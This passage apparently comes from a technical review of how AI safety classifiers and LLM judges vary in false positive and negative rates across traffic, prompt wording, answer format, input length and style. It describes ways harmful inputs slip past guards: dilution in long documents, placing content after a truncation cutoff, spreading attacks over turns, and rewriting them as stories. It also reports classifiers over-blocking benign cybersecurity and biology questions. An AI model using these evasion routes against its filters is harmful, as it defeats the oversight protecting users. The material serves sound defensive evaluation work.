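| softAge | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| 10k_prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| enron | 10,000 | 17.4% |

Fomin's overall FPR of 6.8% is the average of these rates, weighted by the number of prompts. Without the emails it would be 3.4%. A company that wants to screen email should expect a rate closer to the one in the last row, though that rate comes from only one firm's emails.

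Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can do well on them in cross-validation just by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. It is uncertain whether this shortcut explains the gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC barely changed, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making classifiers work on new data did not close it either. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later raised the AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points by adding a short instruction after the user's message, but they do not claim to have eliminated the gap.

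The 0.912 figure does not predict how well a classifier will do in a particular product. Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the problem if the datasets were built in similar ways, and can err in either direction if they don't resemble real traffic. Results also depend on the model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one set of prompt injections that it had not been trained on, while the probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

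### Difficult cases

Medical researchers call a related problem the spectrum effect, in which a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients who take it. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers and 50% of early ones. With the same definition of cancer, the test's sensitivity is 86% in a hospital where 80% of cancer patients have advanced disease and 59% in a screening programme where only 20% do.

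Specificity can shift for a similar reason. A specialist clinic sees a larger share of ill patients than a screening programme does, and its healthy patients are harder to recognise because their doctors referred them for symptoms that resemble the disease. The base rate and the FPR may therefore rise together. A chatbot for security professionals may likewise attract more attackers than a recipe app, and more harmless questions that look like attacks. A developer who calculates the chatbot's precision using its higher base rate but the recipe app's FPR will then overestimate it.

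*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studies classifiers on responses that are unusually hard to judge. In many safety tests, researchers attack a language model with prompts meant to get around its safeguards, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether each response is harmful. Attacks can distort the responses, and models differ in how they write. Some subjects are also harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to judge than explicit violence. The study compared the verdicts of four judges with human labels for 6,642 responses. The responses came from four models and were produced using five methods, ranging from plain requests to automated attacks.

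On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges scored close to the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. An attack's effect also depended on the model attacked. On responses to plain requests, another judge was 45% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% accurate for a larger Gemma model. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%.

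These figures come from a sample weighted towards borderline responses, so they don't mean that the judges are right half the time in general. The researchers first ran an additional judge, StrongREJECT, on all responses, and people labelled only those it flagged. The labellers found 5,205 of the 6,642 harmless, so 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. (The paper's text mistakenly prints this percentage next to the harmful responses.) The sample leaves out everything StrongREJECT passed, and much of that consisted of plain refusals, which most judges would probably get right.

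The labelling rule may also account for some of the errors. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model showed it was willing to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work, and a judge may have learned a different criterion.

Researchers count flagged responses as successful attacks, so false positives inflate the reported success rate. In one comparison, the attack that looked most successful became the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. This attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake.

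### When reweighting works

Even if the developer knows the new route's mix of traffic types, reweighting can fail because the types are too coarse or because nobody has tested the classifier on some of them.

Cybersecurity, for example, is too broad a type. Fable 5's filters blocked none of the tester's 15 computer-security questions, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block tasks of this kind. The tester suggests that the filter may target code and practical operations more than concepts. If so, the zero block rate on the exam questions would greatly underestimate the rate for a service that helps people analyse software.

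The life-science type is also too coarse, since its 71% combines 100% for high-school biology, 60% for college chemistry and 53% for college medicine. The estimate for the biology tutoring service holds only if its questions are split equally among the three. The rate for a service that covers only high-school biology should be near 100%. But finer types have fewer inputs each, and the high-school biology result, 15 blocks out of 15, is still compatible with a true rate as low as 82%.

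If nobody has tested a type, reweighting can only give a range. Let u be the share of benign traffic that belongs to untested types, and let S be the sum of share times FPR over the tested ones. The overall FPR must then lie between S and S + u. Suppose the homework service with the estimated FPR of 1.4% starts to give feedback on essays, which come to make up a tenth of its benign traffic. If the old questions keep their mix, they contribute 0.9 × 1.4%, or about 1.3%, and the overall FPR could be anything from 1.3% to 11.3%. Assuming that essays behave like the other inputs would narrow the range, but the assumption could be wrong. In Fomin's data, it would have put the FPR for emails at 3.4%, the average of the other benign datasets, when the actual FPR was 17.4%.

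For the FNR, even the mix of harmful requests is hard to measure. An operator can read a random sample of its traffic to learn what its benign requests are about, but the sample will contain very few harmful ones. Most of the harmful requests the operator knows about are ones its classifier flagged, so the types the classifier misses look rarer than they are.

The bias can be large. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 97.4% of direct requests for harmful content but only 27.4% of prompt injections hidden in outside data. The lower rate is expected because Llama Guard was designed for conversations. Suppose an email assistant receives 1,000 harmful inputs of each kind. Llama Guard would flag 974 direct requests and 274 injections, so injections would appear to make up 22% of the harmful traffic instead of half. Reweighting with this apparent mix would give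 an FNR of 18%, but the true FNR would be 38%.

The developer can correct the mix by dividing each count by the share the classifier catches, which gives 974/0.974 and 274/0.274, or 1,000 each. This works only if the catch rates from Fomin's datasets hold for the assistant's own traffic, and it cannot recover a type that the classifier misses completely. The correction can also go out of date quickly, because attackers who notice injections getting through are likely to send more of them.

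## Differences in prompt wording and answer format

A new prompt can change how a classifier labels the same request, whereas a new mix of inputs only changes how often each type of request appears. Prompt changes mostly affect classifiers that consist of a general-purpose language model and a prompt.

### How a prompt turns a language model into a classifier

A typical classification prompt contains an instruction, definitions of the categories, the input and a requested answer format. The model writes an answer, and software then parses it to extract a verdict. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats a model f and a prompt p together as a classifier f(p, x), which blocks or passes each input x. The classifier's missed-attack rate and benign pass rate both depend on p.

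A reworded prompt often acts like a moved threshold. The answer format that Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, used to compare content moderation models shows why. The prompt offers two options, (A) to flag the content and (B) not to. The model assigns a probability to each letter and picks the likelier one, so it flags an input x when

L(x) = log [P(A) / P(B)] > 0.

Suppose a rewording adds the same amount c to L for every input. The model now flags an input whenever the old L(x) is above −c, which is equivalent to moving the threshold from 0 to −c. If c is 0.5, a question about poisonous gases that used to score −0.3 is now flagged, while a soup recipe that scored −12 still passes. When c is positive, the FPR can only rise and the FNR can only fall, even though the threshold setting is unchanged.

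Real rewordings change L by different amounts for different inputs. This also changes the order of the inputs, so both error rates can get worse or better at once.

### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much prompt wording alone can change a classifier's verdicts. Zhang sent the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to six language models and collected one response to each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response under 12 different prompts.

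All 12 prompts defined a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. Half of the prompts told the judge to check the response claim by claim, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, changing the wording but not the structure or framing. The table gives the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful.

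| Prompt design | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall verdict, expert persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall verdict, no persona | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The measured harmful rate for the same responses from the same model was 13.3% under one prompt and 37.5% under another. Rewording alone accounts for up to 20.1 points of this difference (the first row, before rounding). The design of the prompt mattered less. Across all six models, the average harmful rate was 13.6% for overall verdicts and 10.7% for claim-by-claim checks. It was 12.9% for prompts without a persona and 11.4% for prompts with one.

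In the last row, the harmful rate was 20.3% with version 2 and 37.5% with version 3, although their instructions are similar. Version 2's is "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and version 3's is "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Zhang suggests that the persona in version 3, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may make the judge stricter. The persona can't be the whole explanation, because version 3 also gave DeepSeek the highest rates when there was no persona.

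The effect varied greatly between the models that wrote the responses.

| Model that wrote the responses | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
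| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across the 12 prompts. The judge and the prompts were the same as for DeepSeek, so the difference must come from the responses. Perhaps most of GPT-4.1's were plain refusals, which the judge would pass under any prompt. A developer who tested the prompts only on GPT-4.1's responses would conclude that wording hardly matters, which is far from true for DeepSeek's.

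The subject of the request made a similar difference. The harmful rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests, by 5.4 for misinformation, by 4.3 for chemical and biological harm and by 3.5 for cybercrime. It did not move at all for harassment, but there the judge found nothing harmful under any prompt, so the result says little about how it would treat a harmful response. Copyright makes up a quarter of the 400 requests and seems to account for most of the overall movement. (This split is approximate. The averages that Zhang gives for the categories imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, and the main results imply 12.2%.)

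Zhang attributes the copyright result to responses whose harmfulness people could reasonably dispute, such as paraphrases of protected text. The shared definition may also contribute. "Actionable information" is a natural description of instructions for making a poison, but not of a passage from a novel, so the judge had to interpret the definition itself.

### What the disagreements prove without labels

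Nobody labelled Zhang's responses by hand, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate. But when two prompts give different verdicts on a response, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of responses on which they disagree.

The highest and lowest harmful rates that the 12 prompts give for DeepSeek differ by 24.2 points, so those two prompts disagree on at least 24.2% of the responses. One of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 24.2%, and at least one prompt is wrong on 12.1% or more. Pairing the other prompts in the same way, the second-highest rate with the second-lowest and so on, brings the total for all six pairs to at least 93.3%. On average, the 12 prompts are therefore wrong on at least 7.8% of DeepSeek's responses. The true average could be much higher, since all 12 may be wrong about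 the same response.

These minimums are approximate. Zhang dropped the 4.6% of verdicts the software could not parse, so two prompts may have lost verdicts on different responses. Even if each of the two extreme prompts lost 5% of its verdicts in the least favourable way, they would still disagree on about 18% of responses, and one would be wrong on at least 9%.

The same data also limit the FPR and FNR. If a share b of the responses is harmful, the share that a prompt flags is

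b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR.

This share rises by 24.2 points between the two extreme prompts. The rise is a weighted average of the fall in the FNR and the rise in the FPR, so at least one of those changes must be 24.2 points or more (again ignoring the dropped verdicts). A developer who measured both rates under one of these prompts and quoted them for the other would have at least one rate wrong by that much.

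### Error rates moved while rankings mostly held

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, have the labels that Zhang lacks. They study classifiers that look for false references in scientific papers, such as an invented article or a real one with the wrong authors. In one experiment, they tested four language models on 150 references, 69 valid and 81 false, using four prompts. The first was their default, the second left out its list of error types, the third encouraged the model to answer "uncertain" when in doubt, and the fourth was a compressed version. The table gives the FPR followed by the FNR, both excluding "uncertain" answers.

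| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 12.1% / 9.1% | 58.0% / 8.6% | 89.9% / 2.5% | 13.0% / 53.1% |
| No list of error types | 10.1% / 25.6% | 42.0% / 19.8% | 76.8% / 6.2% | 8.7% / 63.0% |
| Encourages "uncertain" | 1.5% / 33.3% | 25.0% / 20.0% | 60.0% / 12.8% | 8.7% / 61.7% |
| Compressed | 7.4% / 24.1% | 21.2% / 28.0% | 66.7% / 11.1% | 10.1% / 67.9% |

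In all 12 comparisons with the default prompt, the false positive rate (FPR) fell and the false negative rate (FNR) rose, as they would with a higher classification threshold. GPT-5.1's FPR changed the most, falling from 58.0% with the default prompt to 21.2% with the compressed prompt, while its FNR more than tripled. Using its default FPR as an estimate for the compressed prompt would overstate the rate by a factor of almost three.

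These prompts also differ in the information they give the model. Without the list of error types, a model may not count a real paper with the wrong venue as false. That could explain why Sonnet's FNR rose from 9.1% to 25.6% when the list was missing, while its FPR barely changed.

The models' ranking by FPR was much more stable across prompts than the rates were. DeepSeek's lowest rate, 60.0%, was above GPT-5.1's highest, and GPT-5.1's lowest, 21.2%, was above every rate for Sonnet and Gemini. Only Sonnet and Gemini changed places, and they were within two percentage points of each other under both the default prompt and the prompt without the list. The rank correlation between prompts averaged 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

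Kim and colleagues also report that many models wrongly flag papers published after their training data ends. They treat the exact rates as dependent on the prompt, so they base the claim on how the models compare with each other. This is sensible, but it still relies on inference, because their four-prompt experiment covered only four of their models and mostly older papers.

Zhang's rankings held only partly across prompts. DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed places. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of these two depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the samples. Two models seem to keep their order under a new prompt when the gap between their rates is large compared with how much the prompt changes those rates. Measuring that change requires testing several prompts.

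Like a matching ranking, a high correlation between the scores from two prompts doesn't show that the error rate stayed the same. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, reworded the prompt of its safety judge and reports that the new scores, which run from 0 to 1, correlated more than moderately with the old ones. But the correlation would be perfect even if the new prompt raised every score by 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would then also flag every input that used to score between 0.3 and 0.5.

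Deliberate changes to a prompt also change the error rates. Kim and colleagues used an automatic search to rewrite the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to maximise the average of its detection rate and its specificity. On references that the search had not used, the FPR fell from 46.8% to 22.4% and the FNR rose from 12.9% to 25.4%. The average rose from 70.2% to 76.1% on those references, compared with a rise from 70.0% to 80.0% on the references that guided the search. A team that tunes a prompt and then reports its error rates on the tuning data will usually overestimate the prompt's performance in the same way.

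### Predicting error rates from published accuracy

If a published figure describes exactly the same prompt, it can be a fairly good guide. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with language models that judge whether a response to a reasoning question agrees with a reference answer. If a rejected response counts as a flag, the FPR is the share of correct responses that the judge rejects, and the FNR is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. On a benchmark where half of the responses are correct, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two rates, so

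FPR + FNR = 2(1 − accuracy).

Before collecting any data, Zhang and Martinez used this formula to predict the sum for five judges from the benchmark's published accuracy figures. They then ran the judges on 150 items with human labels.

| Judge | Predicted FPR + FNR | Measured FPR + FNR |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b-it | 94.7% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.4% | 11.0% |
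| Qwen3-32B | 8.4% | 13.2% |

The predictions were off by at most 6.1 points, but errors of this size are large relative to the accurate judges' sums. Qwen3-32B's sum was more than 50% higher than predicted. With only 150 items, chance could produce differences this large, though four of the five judges did worse than predicted. The formula also predicts only the sum of FPR and FNR. A judge with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10% has the same accuracy on this benchmark as one with the rates reversed, but the two would behave very differently in a product.

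This test was close to ideal for carrying a rate over, because the models, benchmark, labels and exact prompt wording were all the same. Zhang and Martinez also ran two other prompts, for which they published no predictions. One only added a request to rate the difficulty of each item. The judges gave ten verdicts on every item. Adding the request changed more than two of the ten on only 1.2% and 2.0% of items for the two largest models, but on about a fifth of items for the two smallest.

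The other prompt left out the reference answer, so the judge had to solve the question itself. On a harder set of questions, each of the seven judges in the study had an FPR and FNR that added up to between 110% and 132%, compared with 100% for a coin flip. The judges were still answering the same question about the same responses, but without information they needed. A user could not have predicted this result from any accuracy figure measured with the original prompt.

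### When rewording makes little difference

The best evidence that wording can be unimportant comes from *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026). Çelebi and Penczynski used three codebooks, the manuals researchers write for human annotators, as prompts. One task was to tell promises from empty talk in chat messages from an economic game. The other two were to grade how many steps ahead a player was thinking. Four models did each task, once with the full codebook and once with one-line descriptions of the categories.

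Çelebi and Penczynski then varied the layout of the prompts, for instance by removing headings or turning lists into prose. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in 2 of 48 comparisons with the full codebook and in 12 of 48 with the one-line descriptions. Half of those 12 came from the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point for every model when the prompt contained no worked examples. When it did contain examples, the smaller models' accuracy sometimes changed more.

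The content of the prompt mattered far more on the two strategic tasks. On one of them, GPT 5.4's accuracy rose from 47.4% with one-line descriptions to 81.3% with the full codebook. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording is usually a sign of a weak model or a prompt that leaves out too much. They suggest paraphrasing the prompt as a test. If the results change, the definitions probably need more detail. This explanation would fit Zhang's experiment, where the shared definition was short and most of the change came from copyright, but it is a guess because Zhang did not try a longer definition.

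This doesn't justify rewording a safety classifier's prompt without a new test, for three reasons. First, the study measures accuracy, which can stay the same while the two error rates move in opposite directions. In the experiment with references, GPT-5.1 was right about 103 of the 150 under the default prompt and 105 without the list of error types, but its FPR fell by 16 points and its FNR rose by 11.

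Second, Çelebi and Penczynski kept only messages on which two human annotators agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes many borderline cases, where a small shift in the model's judgement is most likely to change the verdict. Third, as they say, text from economic experiments is a best case, because players follow fixed rules and write about a narrow range of subjects. Requests to a chatbot are much more varied.

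Hu found that paraphrasing the prompt barely changed either the FPR or the FNR of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. So rewording a prompt doesn't always change error rates much, even for a small model. A team can easily check the effect on its own classifier by running the same inputs through both prompts.

### Answer format

Hu also swapped the letters of the two answers while leaving every definition unchanged. On a set of everyday moral judgements, Gemma-2-9B's FPR fell from 26% to 4% and its FNR rose from 6% to 46%. A bias toward the letter A would explain the direction of these changes, since A meant "flag" before the swap and "do not flag" after it. A programmer tidying up the code could easily reorder the two options and cause a similar shift without thinking of it as a change to the classifier.

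The format also affects how often the software fails to find a verdict. Hu's two-letter format produced 2 unusable answers out of 8,388. Zhang asked for a verdict and a rationale in JSON and lost 4.6% of answers. Zhang and Martinez lost 5.8% overall and 23% from their smallest model. Two routes with the same prompt can also lose different shares of answers, for example because one receives longer inputs.

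An evaluator can count unusable answers as flags, count them as passes, or drop them. Let u be the share of benign inputs without a usable verdict, v the corresponding share of harmful inputs, and FPR and FNR the error rates among usable verdicts. The error rates for the whole route are then as follows.

| Treatment of unusable answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as flags | (1 − u)FPR + u | (1 − v)FNR |
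| Count as passes | (1 − u)FPR | (1 − v)FNR + v |
| Drop | FPR | FNR |

GPT-5.1's results under the prompt that encouraged "uncertain" show how much this can matter. The model answered "uncertain" for 29 of the 150 references, and the published rates imply that 13 of those references were valid and 16 were false. An "uncertain" is a deliberate answer, not a parsing failure, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

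| Treatment of the 29 "uncertain" answers | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as flags | 39.1% (27 of 69) | 16.0% (13 of 81) |
| Count as passes | 20.3% (14 of 69) | 35.8% (29 of 81) |
| Drop | 25.0% (14 of 56) | 20.0% (13 of 65) |

A low FPR is especially sensitive to how the evaluation counts unusable verdicts. If the homework app's classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign messages and fails to return a usable verdict on another 2%, and the app blocks whatever it can't parse, the FPR is about 3%. The correct way to count unusable verdicts is to match what the route's own software does with them. Dropping them doesn't match any real route, because a product has to do something with every message.

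Evaluators can report all three versions, as some of these studies do. Zhang and Martinez found that the choice moved the sum of the two error rates by at most 6.1 points, and by less than 2 points for five of their seven judges. Zhang also reports a recount and concludes that the main findings hold, but the recount seems to use other data. With unusable answers dropped, GLM-5's harmful rate moves by 6.4 points between prompts in the recount, compared with 18.6 in the main results. The recount's largest movement, 25.0 points, matches a supplementary experiment with three different judge models. The effect of the dropped verdicts on the main results is therefore still unclear.

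## Differences in the length and form of the input

A classifier rarely receives a request exactly as the user sent it. In the earlier example, the homework app forwards only the latest message, while the API forwards whole conversations, cut at a maximum length. Let g(x) be the text that a route produces from a request x. The route's verdict is f(g(x)), so two routes with the same model, prompt and threshold can return different verdicts on the same request because g differs.

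### A harmful passage in a long document

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how input length affects guard models, which are language models trained further to judge whether text is safe. They surrounded each labelled text from 17 public safety benchmarks with English Wikipedia passages to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. The Wikipedia passages are harmless, so the correct verdict is the same at every length.

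The study covers 15 guard configurations (13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting). The share of harmful texts they caught was on average 50 percentage points lower for the longest inputs than for the shortest. The table gives some of the results as error rates.

| Guard model | FNR at 256 words | FNR at 32,768 words | FPR at 256 words | FPR at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
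| gpt-oss-safeguard | 16.3% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard | 8.1% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33.9% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard | 13.6% | 99.9% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 58.6% | 100% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 26.9% | 77.0% | 13.3% | 12.0% |

Llama Guard 3 caught 66% of the harmful texts in the shortest inputs and 14.5% in the longest, while gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 84% to 69%. Length also changed the rankings. WildGuard did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard on short inputs but caught almost nothing at full length. ShieldGemma had a false positive rate of 0% on the longest inputs because it had stopped flagging anything.

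The average FPR changed by only 1.3 points. The paper's text describes an increase, but the rows of its table average to a decrease. Eleven configurations wrongly flagged fewer inputs at full length, and four wrongly flagged more. Chen and colleagues attribute the four increases to answers that their software could not parse. WildGuard gave no usable verdict on 40% of the longest inputs, and the researchers counted all of these as errors. In an app that lets through any input whose verdict it can't parse, WildGuard's FPR would be much lower.

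The choice of filler probably also kept the FPR down. Chen and colleagues screened the Wikipedia passages with several guard models and dropped any passage that at least one model flagged. Real contracts, novels and medical records have not been screened this way, and every extra page is another chance for a false positive. The fall in recall is good evidence about long inputs, but the steady FPR is much weaker.

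### Length or dilution

A guard model might miss a harmful passage because it handles long inputs badly, or because the passage makes up too little of the input. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs that are just as long but consist entirely of copies of the harmful text.

Average recall across the 13 models fell from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, and from 85% to 67.5% with repeated copies. Length alone therefore seems to account for about 18 points of the 51-point drop with filler, and dilution for most of the other 33. The split is approximate because repeating the harmful text a hundred times gives a model a hundred chances to detect it, which may hide part of the effect of length.

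The researchers found a plausible mechanism in six of the models. When a language model produces a verdict, it spreads a fixed amount of weight, called attention, over the tokens (words or pieces of words) it has read. The weight on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five from the shortest to the longest inputs, and the models' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank with it.

They also tested inputs of about 8,000 words or more with parts hidden from the models. Hiding the filler raised recall from 48% to 70%. Hiding the harmful text and leaving an equally short piece of filler lowered recall to 24%, so shortening the input does not help unless the harmful part stays visible. The models flagged that 24% without seeing the harmful text, so some of the correct flags on full inputs may also have had nothing to do with it.

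Harmful requests were also easier to catch at the start or end of a long prompt than in the middle, by 31 points at about 16,000 words. The kind of filler made a smaller difference. In a further test of six models, recall fell by 41 points when the filler came from real chats, 35 when it was code and 33 when it was Chinese text.

All these inputs are artificial. In a real document, the text around a harmful passage is often about the same subject, and filler on a related subject raised recall, though by less than 5 points. A developer can reasonably expect a higher FNR on long documents than on short messages, but the size of the increase may differ from the table, which covers only artificial inputs.

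### Truncation and chunking

Many apps shorten long inputs before classifying them. The simplest method is truncation, which keeps the beginning and discards the rest. If an app sends Llama Guard 3 only the first 4,096 words of a 32,768-word document, and a harmful passage is equally likely to be anywhere in the document, the classifier receives the passage one time in eight. At 4,096 words, Llama Guard 3 flags 26% of inputs with a harmful passage and 3% of those without one, so it would flag about 6% of the harmful documents after truncation. It flags 14.5% when given the whole document.

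A test on harmless documents would hardly reveal the difference, since the false positive rate would be 2.7% with truncation and 1.8% without. The 6% figure also holds only if nobody is trying to evade the filter. An attacker who knows about the truncation can always put the harmful passage after the cutoff.

Chunking avoids this problem by splitting the document into pieces and classifying each one separately. Chen and colleagues tested a version that flags the whole document if any chunk is flagged. A harmful passage makes up a much larger share of its chunk than of the document, so the guard model is more likely to detect it. But each chunk of a harmless document is another chance for a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate (FPR) of six guard models.

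| Document length | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

Splitting a 32,768-word document into 64-word chunks produces 512 separate inputs, and the guard models wrongly flagged three-quarters of documents split this way. The error rate could be higher on real documents, because the researchers had carefully screened the filler text. A vendor could also quote the false positive rate per chunk, which would be far lower than the share of customers' documents that the product blocks.

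Chen and colleagues reduce this drawback by choosing the chunk size according to the input's length. On their test set, this raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65 to 82. It also raised the false positive rate (FPR) from 17% to 29% and nearly tripled the amount of text to process for the longest inputs. A second method, which strengthens certain parts of the model's attention to harmful text, raised F1 to 76 with an FPR of 22%. It requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed API can't use it.

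### Averages and maximums inside a probe

The same trade-off appears within probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe is a small model that computes a score for each token from the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then combines these into one score for the whole prompt. Probes need very little extra computation because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway.

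Whether a probe flags a short harmful passage depends on how it combines the token scores. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive ones are harmful and score 8 each, while the other 990 score −1. With a threshold of 0, a probe that averages the scores gets −0.91 and passes the prompt, while a probe that takes the maximum gets 8 and flags it. But the second probe would also flag a harmless prompt in which a single token happened to score 8, which is likely in a prompt of a million tokens.

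Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, which averages the scores in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, the window with the ten harmful tokens averages 8 and the probe flags the prompt. A window with one stray 8 and nine scores of −1 averages −0.1, so the harmless prompt passes. (The real probe uses weighted averages and several sets of scores, but the principle is the same.)

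The researchers trained these probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on nine types of input. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly code. The last column of the table is for an ordinary language model given a classification prompt.

| Type of input | Rate | Probe, weighted average | Probe, maximum | Probe, windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
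| Short everyday coding requests | FPR | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long everyday coding requests | FPR | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short harmless security questions | FPR | 10.1% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | FPR | 3.3% | 70.5% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | FNR | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long prompts containing an attack | FNR | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
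| Attacks spread over a conversation | FNR | 35.9% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks added | FNR | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | FNR | 43.4% | 3.9% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

All four classifiers miss between 8% and 10% of short attacks. On long prompts, the averaging probe misses 88% of attacks, and a simpler probe that takes a plain average misses 99%. The maximum probe misses none of the long attacks but flags 44% of harmless long prompts. The results on short inputs don't predict these differences.

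The window probe did well on both kinds of long prompt. Training an averaging probe on long prompts also worked, with an FNR of 1.3% and an FPR of 1.2%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither probe did as well on attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The window probe missed 26% of them, and the averaging probe trained on long prompts missed 29%. An app that checks only the latest message may also miss these attacks, because that message may look harmless without the earlier ones.

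Some of the rates are imprecise. The published percentages for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which implies that the test included only 61 such conversations. The window probe's 11.5% false-flag rate would then mean 7 false flags, with a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 22%.

Kramár and colleagues also combine the nine rates into one weighted error, in which a false flag on everyday traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The window probe's weighted error is 2.6%. The weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but a reader who saw only the 2.6% would not know that the probe misses 42% of attacks written as stories.

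### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Because running a language model on every prompt is expensive, Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage system. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges only the prompts in between. One version had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The most accurate version had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

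For the most accurate version, the main text reports that about 8% of prompts reach the language model, while an appendix reports about 3%. Whichever figure is correct, the share would differ on other routes because it depends on how much of the traffic resembles an attack.

The language model can correct the probe only when the probe is uncertain. If an averaging probe gives a long prompt a very low score because harmless code surrounds the attack, the prompt passes without reaching the language model. The two-stage classifier therefore needs a first stage that works on inputs of the length and form that the route receives.

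### Style

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the stories in the table above to disguise attacks. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of style can also matter when nobody is trying to deceive the classifier. A language model rewrote 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses to harmful requests as bullet points, as news and as stories. New human labels matched the original ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had almost no effect on whether people considered a response harmful. Here are four judges' results for the original responses and the stories.

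| Judge | FNR, original | FNR, story | FPR, original | FPR, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

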